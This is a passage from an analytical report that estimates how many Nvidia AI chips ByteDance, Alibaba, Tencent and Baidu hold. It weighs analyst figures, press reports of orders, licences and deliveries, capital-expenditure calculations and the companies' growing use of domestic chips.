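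The business magazine Caijing gave the largest stock figure, reporting that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips (Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*). At $12,200 each, that sum would buy 1.1 million H20s, three quarters of all the H20s officially sold to China. It more likely included other chips, complete servers or undelivered orders. Caijing also reported that Tencent and Alibaba had bought chips from ByteDance's stock. A count based on Nvidia's original customers would miss such resales.

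### What analysts sell and what they know

Omdia's clients pay for the details. Its July 2025 announcement listed companies' stockpiles of Nvidia GPUs among the report's contents but gave no numbers. A striking figure released for free can advertise a paid report, although clients with their own information would notice if Omdia were often badly wrong. The disclaimer in *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot* (Galabov, 2026), a free Omdia publication, describes the firm's data and opinions as "not representations of fact".

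Brokers have a different interest, because their clients trade shares in the companies concerned. GMT Eight's *Explosive Growth Anticipated As Morgan Stanley Forecasts 72% Five‑Year CAGR* (2026) reported that the investment bank Morgan Stanley had combined a forecast of rapid growth in China's AI cloud market with a recommendation to hold more Alibaba shares. The bank estimated ByteDance's 2026 capital expenditure at 250 billion yuan, but that is not a chip count. This interest does not show that any particular number is biased.

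Forecasts made in 2025 give readers a reason to treat estimates of future demand with care. In July, Jefferies estimated that Chinese demand for H20s could reach 1.8 million, as Investing.com reported in *Nvidia's H20 stockpile won't meet accelerating China demand* (2025). Bernstein assumed that Nvidia would recover about $10.5 billion of lost H20 sales that year, but those sales barely resumed. The forecasts were wrong mostly because of politics, and the analysts' contacts at server factories could not have told them what regulators would decide.

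The analysts' main advantage is still their contacts, who give them information that does not appear in Nvidia's accounts. Bernstein relies on "channel checks", or enquiries among suppliers, distributors and customers. Jefferies heard about ByteDance's larger order from its contacts before, by its own estimate, deliveries had begun. SemiAnalysis tracks monthly orders and shipments of racks that hold Nvidia's newer chips. But contacts may hear of the same order from two suppliers, or see a shipment without knowing who will end up owning the servers.

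Purchase estimates also leave out rented chips. SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as one of the world's largest renters of GPUs and a major customer of Oracle in Malaysia.

### The published company figures

The table gathers the company-level figures discussed above. Only two of them describe stock.

| Estimate | Date | Company | Amount | Chips | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatePost, in JW Insights | June 2023 | ByteDance | 100,000 | A100, H800 | Deliveries and pending orders |
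| Press report, in TMTPost | 2023 | ByteDance | At least 10,000 | Nvidia GPUs, models not given | Stock |
| Press report, in TMTPost | 2023 | ByteDance | 70,000 | A800 | Order for 2024 |
| Omdia, in Wallstreetcn | December 2023 | Tencent | 50,000 | H800 | Purchases in 2023 |
| Omdia, in Wallstreetcn | December 2023 | Baidu | 30,000 | H800 | Purchases in 2023 |
| Omdia, in Wallstreetcn | December 2023 | Alibaba | 25,000 | H800 | Purchases in 2023 |
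| Jefferies, in Boughedda | April 2024 | ByteDance | 300,000 | H20 | Order |
| Jefferies, in Boughedda | April 2024 | Tencent | 12,000 | H20 | Order |
| Omdia, in the NZ Herald | December 2024 | ByteDance and Tencent | About 230,000 each | Hopper, including H20 | Purchases or orders in 2024 |
| Caijing, in Chen | 2025 | ByteDance | About 100 billion yuan | Mainly H20, as reported | Stock, in money |
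| Nikkei Asia, in KrASIA | 2025 | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together | About 1 million | H20 | Request, only partly filled |
| Bernstein, in Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together | Over 80% of Chinese demand | H20 | Demand in 2024 |
| Financial Times, in TechRepublic | August 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent | About 10,000 each | H200 | Deliveries |

Analysts do not appear to have published estimates of how many Nvidia chips ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu holds today. The only figure for the number of chips held is 10,000 for ByteDance, and it dates from 2023. There also seem to be no separate estimates of how many chips Alibaba or Baidu bought in 2024 or later.

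Other well-known firms do not seem to provide chip counts by company. IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards is for the whole country, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market* covers shares of the Chinese market. No such counts from Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley appear to be public.

The 2024 figures are not sound estimates for later years. At 230,000 chips each, ByteDance and Tencent would together have bought 460,000 in 2025, more than the roughly 404,000 H20s that Nvidia delivered to all Chinese buyers between February and April, after which official sales almost stopped. Chinese companies are also moving their spending to domestic chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey that Fortune (2026) reported in July, executives in China expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%.

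## Press reports of orders, licences and deliveries

Most press reports about Chinese companies' Nvidia chips concern orders. Journalists usually hear of an order from unnamed people at the buyer, at Nvidia or at a supplier, often months before any chips ship. These reports can identify individual buyers, which Nvidia's accounts do not. But US or Chinese regulators later blocked much of what Chinese companies had ordered, and reporters have rarely found out how many chips each company received.

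### 2023: $5 billion of A800s and other chips

On 10 August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new US export controls. JW Insights relayed the details. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, according to several people familiar with the matter. The other $4 billion, a figure from two people close to Nvidia, was for chips due in 2024.

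The first amount works out at $10,000 per A800, as does ByteDance's own order for 2024, which Data Center Dynamics put at almost 70,000 A800s for about $700 million. The $4 billion is harder to convert into a number of chips because the published accounts do not break it down by model. It would buy 400,000 A800s at $10,000 each, but only 114,000 to 160,000 H800s at the prices Epoch AI assumes.

Some of these chips may also be among the 100,000 A100s and H800s that ByteDance alone had received or ordered by June 2023, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost. LatePost did not mention A800s, so the purchases may have been separate, but adding the two reports' figures could count the same order twice.

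*Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had completed its 2023 Chinese orders by the start of November. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold 121,000 A800s to China in total, since the four largest buyers would have taken about 100,000 of them.

The chips due in 2024 almost certainly never arrived. In October 2023 the US government announced tighter rules, due to take effect in 30 days, and Nvidia tried to ship some of the 2024 orders before then. The government then told Nvidia that the rules applied immediately. By then, major Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024, according to one person quoted in the Journal's article, which World Trade Scanner carries in full as *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*. Nvidia had to cancel these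 orders unless it obtained licences, and there is no sign that it obtained any.

The timing made the loss larger because Nvidia had not prioritized making A800s and H800s in 2023 and had planned to sell more of them in 2024. ByteDance's 70,000 A800s would have added about 22,000 H100e to its fleet, but any estimate of its holdings should exclude them.

### Early 2025: $16 billion of H20s

The next large orders were for the H20. Liu reported in The Information's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* attributed the figure to two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Chen noted that many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with the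 type of memory Nvidia uses in its Blackwell chips.

Nikkei Asia later reported, in an article reprinted by KrASIA, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, and wanted them by the end of May if possible. The one-million figure came from one person briefed on the matter. Another source valued the orders at more than $12 billion, or about $12,000 per chip. The companies had begun preparing in 2024 for a possible ban, and two sources described ByteDance as among the most aggressive buyers.

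The two reports probably overlap, because both describe a rush for H20s by the same three companies in the same months. The Information's figure also covered other buyers. If the $12 billion was part of the $16 billion, the three companies accounted for about three quarters of the orders.

Nikkei's source had said that the three companies asked for a million H20s and received fewer, but some retellings gave the number requested as the number acquired. Klotz, in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, wrote that the companies had "reportedly accumulated around 1 million H20s".

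### From $16 billion to the chips delivered

Nvidia's accounts show what happened to most of this money. Nvidia (2025) disclosed how much H20 revenue it had earned before the ban and how much it could not ship that quarter. In May 2025 it also forecast that it would lose a further $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter, as Fortune (2025) reported. At $12,000 per chip, the amounts convert as follows:

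- Ordered: $16 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.33 million chips.
- Delivered between late January and the ban: $4.6 billion ÷ $12,000 = 383,000 chips.
- Due by late April but blocked: $2.5 billion ÷ $12,000 = 208,000 chips.
- Expected from May to July but lost: $8 billion ÷ $12,000 = 667,000 chips.

The last three amounts add up to $15.1 billion, or about 1.26 million chips. That is 94% of the value of the reported orders.

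This close match makes The Information's figure credible. It also suggests that Nvidia had planned to fill nearly all the orders by the end of July, and that the ban, not inflated ordering, caused most of the shortfall. Nvidia told investors in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that its $4.5 billion write-down related to orders it had received before 9 April, so it had already begun building or buying parts for them.

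The amounts may not cover exactly the same chips, however. Some of the $4.6 billion may have paid for H20s that companies ordered in 2024, and the $8 billion may include sales that Nvidia expected but had no orders for yet. Chips ordered in early January could also have shipped before Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January.

Chinese buyers thus received about 29% of their orders by value. (At Epoch AI's price of $11,400 per chip, they received 404,000 chips rather than 383,000.) Counting the full order as chips held would overstate China's holdings by about 142,000 H100e, more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for all official Nvidia chips in the country.

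The delivery total covers all Chinese buyers. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent accounted for three-quarters of deliveries, as they did of orders, they received about 290,000 H20s between them in that period. Nikkei's source said only that Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth before the ban, which is consistent with that estimate.

### ByteDance's reported stockpile and resales

Caijing's April 2025 report of a 100-billion-yuan stockpile at ByteDance also covered the resales. Citing people familiar with the matter, the magazine said Tencent had bought about 2 billion yuan's worth of chips in the first quarter, mainly H20s, partly to run its chatbot Yuanbao. Chen's account of the report gives no amount for Alibaba. ByteDance called the information "untrue".

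ByteDance denied the story but did not say which part was wrong, so the denial does not settle whether the rest is accurate. A company might not want to confirm that it holds a large stock of export-controlled chips, but that is not evidence that it has one. The size of the stockpile is still the weakest part of the story, because it is too large to have consisted only of H20s that ByteDance had received.

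The reported sale to Tencent is more plausible and much smaller. Two billion yuan is about $274 million, which buys around 23,000 H20s at $12,000 each, a tenth of the 230,000 chips that Omdia attributed to each company for 2024. If the sale took place, estimates based on Nvidia's original customers overstate ByteDance's holdings by about 23,000 chips and understate Tencent's by the same number. Alibaba's purchases would add an unknown amount to the overstatement of ByteDance's holdings.

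Tencent may also have bought only the use of chips in ByteDance's data centres, in which case ByteDance would still own them. Caijing reported that ByteDance offers less than 10% of its computing power for sale through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. But Caijing described purchases of GPUs, which suggests that Tencent bought the hardware itself.

### After the ban: licences without sales

The US began approving H20 sales to China in July 2025, but few orders followed. Nvidia said that a few customers in China had obtained licences. The large purchase orders it had hoped for in the quarter to October "never materialized", according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

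In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia had designed to meet the US rules. Several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report based on three people familiar with the matter.

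Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, says instead that the card failed because Chinese companies hoped Washington would soon allow more powerful chips and so showed little interest in it. Both accounts could be true. Tens of thousands of cards is few compared with the million H20s that three companies had wanted a few months earlier.

### 2026: H200 licences for 100,000 chips, deliveries of 10,000

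An export licence caps the number of chips a company may buy but does not show how many it has ordered. Ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, according to reports from May 2026 cited in PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Kína óriáscégei hirtelen Nvidia chipeket kezdtek felhalmozni*. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. That month a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

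The first sizable deliveries reported, about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, and a few other companies expected similar shipments soon. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that cited two people with knowledge of the matter. ByteDance and Tencent each had a limit of 100,000 chips. If all ten licensed companies had the same limit, they could have bought a million in total, close to the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that US records list as approved.

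Beijing kept most of the permitted chips off the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips. Chinese regulators told the companies they could ship those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime. This may not have helped much, because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

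The August figure covers only chips that entered mainland China. ByteDance or Tencent could own more H200s in Hong Kong or abroad, which would count towards its holdings, but there are no published figures for such deliveries.

The 10,000 chips are still a useful addition for each company, with about 29% of the arithmetic power of the 230,000 H20s that Omdia's estimate for 2024 suggests each had bought. But the total per company was still about 10,000 in November, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. Nvidia's forecast of 17 November assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

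### October 2026: three million workstation cards

The largest order reported so far is for a less powerful product, the RTX PRO 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of these cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, and it complies with US export rules. Stan reported that the companies plan to use it mainly to run models for users.

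Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee the orders, according to the same two people and a third source. One source said that buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said that Nvidia could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027, while all Chinese customers together had ordered more than six million. Filling 5% to 10% of those orders would therefore take 10% to 20% of that maximum.

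Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described a rise in orders from $35 billion to $70 billion, but the two figures probably cover different groups of buyers. The $35 billion was for three companies only. At the $11,000 per card that Tom's Hardware gives, $70 billion would buy about 6.4 million cards, close to the total Reuters had already reported for all Chinese customers.

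Bloomberg's sources expected Nvidia to deliver "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards over the following few months. One per cent of 6.4 million is 64,000, which is consistent with "some tens of thousands". The earlier forecast of 5% to 10% may cover a longer period, so it does not necessarily conflict with this estimate.

These orders add almost nothing to any company's fleet as of December 2026. Nvidia told customers to expect early samples that month and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. The number of cards delivered after that will depend partly on how much manufacturing capacity Nvidia gives to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. Two of the sources expected Rubin to take much of Nvidia's capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

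### Why companies order more than they receive

The simplest reason orders go unfilled is that governments stop deliveries. American rules blocked the A800 orders for 2024 and most of the H20 orders of 2025, and Chinese policy limited H200 imports. Buyers who expect a ban try to buy several years' supply while they still can, so orders grow just before they become impossible to fill. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling H20s for this reason.

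Rationing can inflate orders too. A company that needs 50,000 cards and expects Nvidia to deliver a tenth of each order has a reason to ask for 500,000. If every buyer does the same, total orders rise tenfold although nobody needs more cards, and Nvidia can fill an even smaller share of them. The RTX PRO 5500 orders are the most likely to be padded this way, because supply is so far short of demand. Their value is roughly what Morgan Stanley expected ByteDance to spend on all its capital investment in 2026.

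A company may also order the same chips twice. Chinese buyers often get Nvidia chips through server makers, so a buyer that wants 50,000 chips could order that many from each of two server makers, planning to cancel the slower order. Nvidia or its suppliers might then see demand for 100,000. There appears to be no public measure of how often this happens.

Some of the gap between orders and deliveries is only delay. Nvidia said in response to the 2023 reports that internet companies often order data-centre components many months in advance.

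Deliveries can't be estimated as a fixed share of orders because the causes of shortfalls differ. The A800 orders for 2023 arrived in full, but buyers received less than a third of the H20s they ordered in early 2025. Applying the H20 ratio to the RTX PRO 5500 orders would give an estimate of about 900,000 cards for the three companies, at least three times what Nvidia's warning implied.

Nvidia has argued openly against the export controls, and reports of billions of dollars in lost orders help its case. People close to the company may therefore be more willing to discuss large orders than small ones, which is a reason to check the numbers. The H20 figure was consistent with Nvidia's accounts.

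### What the orders reveal about demand

Orders are better evidence of which companies want chips than of which companies have them. The main reports from 2023, 2025 and 2026 name ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu was one of the four buyers named in 2023, but the reports on the H20 and the RTX PRO 5500 did not name it. Baidu may have wanted fewer Nvidia chips by then, perhaps because it makes its own, but The Information did not claim to list every buyer.

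The three companies placed about three quarters of the H20 orders in early 2025, if the two reports overlap as they seem to, and about half of the RTX PRO 5500 orders in October 2026. The rest of the 2026 demand may have come from smaller companies or resellers.

Such shares are reliable only if buyers exaggerate to a similar degree. If two companies need 60,000 and 40,000 chips and both ask for ten times as many, the first still has 60% of the orders. If only the first exaggerates, its share rises to 94%. The published totals also aren't broken down among ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so they cannot be used to rank the three.

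In 2025, Chinese companies largely passed over a cut-down workstation card while they waited for something better, but a year later they ordered millions of a similar one. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, two of the sources said that hopes of looser US rules had faded while computing power remained scarce.

The table compares the quantities that companies ordered, had permission to buy and received. Chip counts for the H20 assume $12,000 each.

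| Chip and period | Buyers | Ordered | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800, for 2023 | Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba | About 100,000 | No licence needed | Apparently all |
| A800 and other chips, for 2024 | Major Chinese companies | $4 billion, later over $5 billion | No known licences after October 2023 | Probably none |
| H20, early 2025 | All Chinese buyers | At least $16 billion, or 1.33 million | No licence needed until April 2025 | $4.6 billion, or about 383,000 |
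| H20, August to October 2025 | All buyers | Few | A few customers, quantities unknown | About $50 million, or 4,200 |
| H200, 2026 | ByteDance and Tencent | Unknown | Up to 100,000 each | About 10,000 each on the mainland |
| RTX PRO 5500, October 2026 | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Over 3 million | No licence needed | None yet; perhaps 5% to 10% to follow |
| RTX PRO 5500, October and November 2026 | All Chinese buyers | Over 6 million | No licence needed | None yet; tens of thousands due within months |

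## What the large companies disclose: spending, executives' statements and technical papers

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies, so every quarter they publish how much they have spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, but not how many Nvidia chips they own. Analysts can estimate the number of chips from this spending, but for 2026 the estimate depends mostly on how much of the money went to Nvidia, which the companies also do not disclose.

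### Capex in the latest accounts

Tencent's capital expenditure (capex) has grown the fastest. It reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 13.0 billion yuan a year earlier, according to the results announcement, 腾讯's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Capex for the first nine months was 166.2 billion yuan, up from 59.6 billion.

Alibaba (2026) reported capex of 67.7 billion yuan for the quarter to June, up 75% from a year earlier. It spent 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September, up 60% (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). Baidu's capex for the same quarter was 7.3 billion yuan (凤凰网财经, *百度三季度收入持平利润大降*, 2026). The three companies' capex for the third quarter therefore totalled about 139 billion yuan, or $21 billion.

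Only part of this money pays for AI chips. Tencent's definition of capex also covers ordinary computers, software, data centres, land, offices and some intellectual property. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to general-purpose processors (CPUs), which it needs for AI agents, and to higher prices for chip components. If equipment prices had risen by a quarter, for example, a company that spent 60% more would have got only 28% more equipment.

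Companies also pay for some equipment long before they can use it. 智东西 calculated from Tencent's cash-flow figures that the company had prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing power in the third quarter (*资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一*, 2026). Tencent paid less than that in cash for capex, 65.1 billion yuan according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), so at least some of the prepayments must fall outside capex. They may be for rented computing power.

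Tencent's depreciation gives a rough idea of how much equipment is in use, because a company normally starts to depreciate a server once it is ready for use. Depreciation of property and equipment rose from 7.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.0 billion a year later. If Tencent depreciates the new equipment over five years, or 20 quarters, the increase of 4.7 billion yuan per quarter corresponds to about 94 billion yuan of additional equipment in use. Tencent spent 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 alone. The comparison is crude, because buildings last longer than servers and old machines drop out of the figures, but it suggests that Tencent was not yet using a large part of its recent purchases.

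### From capex to a chip count

The usual calculation has four inputs:

chips = capex × share spent on AI hardware × Nvidia's share of that ÷ price per installed chip

The price per installed chip includes the chip's share of the server and the network, because the company's spending includes them too.

For Tencent, capex in the first nine months of 2026 comes to about $24.4 billion. The other three inputs are assumptions, though there is some evidence for each:

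- **AI hardware, 70% of capex.** Alibaba said in November 2025 that about 120 billion yuan of its capex over four quarters had gone to AI and cloud infrastructure, out of a total of about 127 billion. That share, roughly 95%, is too high for this purpose because it includes buildings and ordinary cloud servers.
- **Nvidia, 20% of AI hardware.** Tencent reportedly planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. That is about 14% of its capex at the 2026 rate, and 20% of a 70% share is also 14%.
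- **$40,000 per installed chip.** The price that Reuters reported for an eight-chip H800 server works out at $35,000 per chip, and networking adds to this.

The result is $24.4 billion × 70% × 20% ÷ $40,000, or about 85,000 chips. The table shows how the result changes when only one input is different.

| Input | Range | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware's share of capex | 50% to 90% | 61,000 to 110,000 |
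| Nvidia's share of AI hardware | 10% to 50% | 43,000 to 214,000 |
| Price per installed chip | $60,000 to $30,000 | 57,000 to 114,000 |
| All three together | Lowest to highest result | 20,000 to 366,000 |

The highest result is 18 times the lowest, and Nvidia's share causes more of the spread than either other input. Even the lowest result is twice the roughly 10,000 H200s Tencent had received on the mainland. If those H200s were the only Nvidia chips it bought in the period, Nvidia's share of its AI hardware spending would be about 2%. A higher share would mean Tencent had bought Nvidia hardware for data centres abroad or had paid for chips that had not arrived.

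Tencent's capex therefore can't establish how many Nvidia chips the company added in 2026. It is more useful as an upper limit on how many it could have afforded, but few published claims would exceed that limit.

### Caijing's estimate for 2024

The method was more promising in 2024, when most of the AI chips that Chinese companies bought came from Nvidia and the H20's price was fairly well known. In November 2024, Caijing used spending to estimate how many AI chips China had added, and ChinaTalk summarised the calculation in English.

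Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 50.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, and Caijing projected over 130 billion for the full year. To this it added 84.5 billion yuan of planned investment by two state-owned telecom operators and at least 27.5 billion by local governments and state firms. From these figures and Nvidia's first-half revenue from China of $6.16 billion, it cautiously estimated 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips for the whole country.

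At $12,200 each, 700,000 H20s would have cost about 61 billion yuan, a quarter of the 242 billion yuan of investment that Caijing had counted. That share is plausible, but so is 40%, which would have bought over 1.1 million chips. Caijing's chip figure also had to include purchases by ByteDance, whose spending was missing from the investment total.

Caijing also cited SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of more than a million H20s and 550,000 domestic chips, but wrote that most people in the Chinese industry did not find it credible. SemiAnalysis's H20 figure now looks more accurate than Caijing's, since Epoch AI's later model puts sales at about 963,000 H20s for the calendar year, about 638,000 of them before October. Caijing may have underestimated the rush of purchases in the last quarter.

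The three companies' projected capex of 130 billion yuan is also a check on the brokers' figures. Omdia's estimate for Tencent and the remainder that Bernstein's figures leave for Alibaba and Baidu add up to 570,000 H20s. These would have cost about 49 billion yuan, or 38% of that capex. The companies could have afforded this, so their capex gives no reason to reject the 570,000 total, although that total fits badly with Omdia's other numbers.

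### ByteDance's leaked budgets

ByteDance is private, and the figures for its spending come from leaks. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance had spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion yuan in 2026, according to 3DTested's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

The first amount, about $11.9 billion, is too large to have been spent entirely on chips for mainland China. Nvidia's H20 sales to China were $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and then almost stopped. Epoch AI's count of 533,000 H20s for the calendar year implies that all Chinese buyers together spent about $6.1 billion. If ByteDance received half of those chips, it spent about $3 billion on them, which leaves nearly $9 billion unexplained.

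The cost of complete servers could explain part of the gap. But even if servers and networking had added 50% to the price of ByteDance's H20s, the gap would still be more than $7 billion. Cheaper Nvidia cards, which IDC counted in large numbers that year, might explain some of the rest.

Purchases for data centres abroad could explain much more. Nvidia may record such sales under other countries, and the chips can be models far more expensive than the H20. At $40,000 per installed chip, $7.3 billion would buy about 180,000 of them. They would have around five times the arithmetic power of the 230,000 H20s that Omdia estimates ByteDance bought in 2024.

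The figure could also be wrong, or it could include rent, or deposits for H20s that Nvidia could not deliver. If it is right, spending abroad is probably the main explanation, because nothing known on the mainland is large enough to account for it. Even so, this is a weak basis for adding 180,000 chips to ByteDance's fleet, because that number rests on one leaked amount and an assumed price.

The 100 billion yuan planned for 2026 should not count towards the fleet. At the same price, it would buy about 350,000 H200s, but ByteDance had a licence for at most 100,000. The 10,000 or so that reached it on the mainland would have cost about 3% of the planned amount.

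### Nvidia budgets for 2027

The most recent report on budgets also comes from unnamed sources. Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), reported on 2 December that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, an amount given by only one source. Two other sources, or possibly the same ones, said Tencent may now move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether.

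Thirty billion yuan is about $4.5 billion, enough for some 110,000 chips at $40,000 each. But the budget may include rent as well as purchases, so it can't be used to work out how many chips Tencent would have added to its fleet.

Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, and it too is moving part of the money to Chinese chips, according to two sources. They described a similar shift at ByteDance. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly the US government enforces its new rule on remote access to chips abroad.

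This is useful evidence about where the companies expected to get Nvidia chips. With H200 shipments to the mainland halted, a budget of this size makes sense mainly for overseas data centres or for workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5500. Capex figures alone would not distinguish between these two uses.

### What executives say about their chip stocks

Executives talk about chips on almost every earnings call, usually about whether they have enough. In November 2025 Tencent's management called its GPU reserves "currently sufficient", according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). The company also expected its 2025 capex to fall short of its earlier guidance. It attributed the shortfall to the availability of AI chips, not to a change in strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

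Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported from the same results that chip supply had limited growth on the Chinese mainland, while Tencent was using A100s and H100s overseas. The statements are compatible, because a company can have enough chips for its own models but too few to rent to cloud customers. An estimate based only on sales to the mainland would miss the H100s used overseas.

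A year later, Tencent wrote in its results that it had allocated more computing power to GPU rental and to selling access to models. 智东西 reported that rental revenue had grown by over 30%. But Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the new US restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power Tencent could rent or build overseas. Yicai Global reported that he expected the company's next model to take longer as a result.

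In November 2025, Alibaba's executives suggested that the company's plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years might be too small, and mentioned supply constraints, according to MarketBeat (2025). But in November 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in governments' policies on computing power might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term target and its total investment. The target was 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to AsiaOne. 饶 reported that Wu still expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

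These statements cannot be converted into chip counts. A company with 500,000 chips may report a shortage while one with 100,000 reports having enough, because their needs differ. Executives also have reason to word their statements carefully, because they want to reassure investors without drawing American or Chinese regulators' attention to a large stock of Nvidia chips. Their remarks are better evidence of change over time within one company than of differences between companies.

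### The part that Chinese chips play

Spending has become a poor guide to Nvidia holdings, mainly because all four hyperscalers now use Chinese AI chips too. One of Reuters' sources said Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026 and should remain so in 2027. Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker in which it has invested. ByteDance buys from Huawei and Cambricon and plans to spend more on chips of its own design.

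ByteDance has smaller suppliers too. In June, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post, citing two sources, that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of AI processors at a favourable price from Iluvatar, a Shanghai company. Neither company commented. An analyst who saw only ByteDance's total chip spending could easily have counted these as Nvidia chips.

Mitchell, the Tencent executive who spoke about capex on the November call, said that domestic chips could now serve efficient models well and that their output was far higher than Tencent had expected a year earlier. Training is harder to move to domestic chips, and Lau's warning about the next model concerned training. Tencent's remaining Nvidia chips are probably more valuable for training than their share of the fleet suggests.

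The latest processor from Alibaba's T-Head is the Zhenwu M890, and T-Head plans to start selling its successor, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba reported that more than 650 outside customers used Zhenwu chips through its cloud, and described software that manages clusters containing several makes of chip. Wu linked a growing supply of T-Head chips to Alibaba's expected return to positive cash flow in late 2028.

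Baidu depends on its own chips more visibly than the other companies do. Its engineers tuned a version of its Ernie model on Kunlunxin's P800 chip, which made it generate text about 6.2 times as fast as before in one test, according to 财新网's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article. Baidu has announced a 1,024-chip system, due for commercial use in 2027. The next Kunlun chip, the M100, should be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

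The same article's headline figure is 191% growth in Baidu's "GPU cloud" revenue. Baidu uses the term for renting out AI accelerators in general, so the growth does not show that it bought more Nvidia GPUs. Baidu's past spending is not a reliable measure of its current stock either. 凤凰网财经 noted that Baidu had written down 16.2 billion yuan of long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice its capex in the same quarter of 2026. If old servers made up much of that, adding up past purchases would overstate what Baidu still uses.

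In-house chips also complicate the calculation. When Alibaba buys chips from T-Head, or Baidu from Kunlunxin, the group's accounts leave out the subsidiary's profit on the sale, so the same capex can buy more computing power than it would from an outside supplier. An analyst who prices these chips at market rates will overstate their cost, leave too little of the capex for Nvidia, and so estimate too few Nvidia chips.

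The companies may move to domestic chips more slowly than they would like. Reuters' sources said Chinese production could not keep up with demand, and the new US rules make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at TSMC or Samsung. The companies may therefore keep their existing Nvidia chips in service longer, in which case older purchases would make up more of their 2027 fleets.

### What technical papers prove

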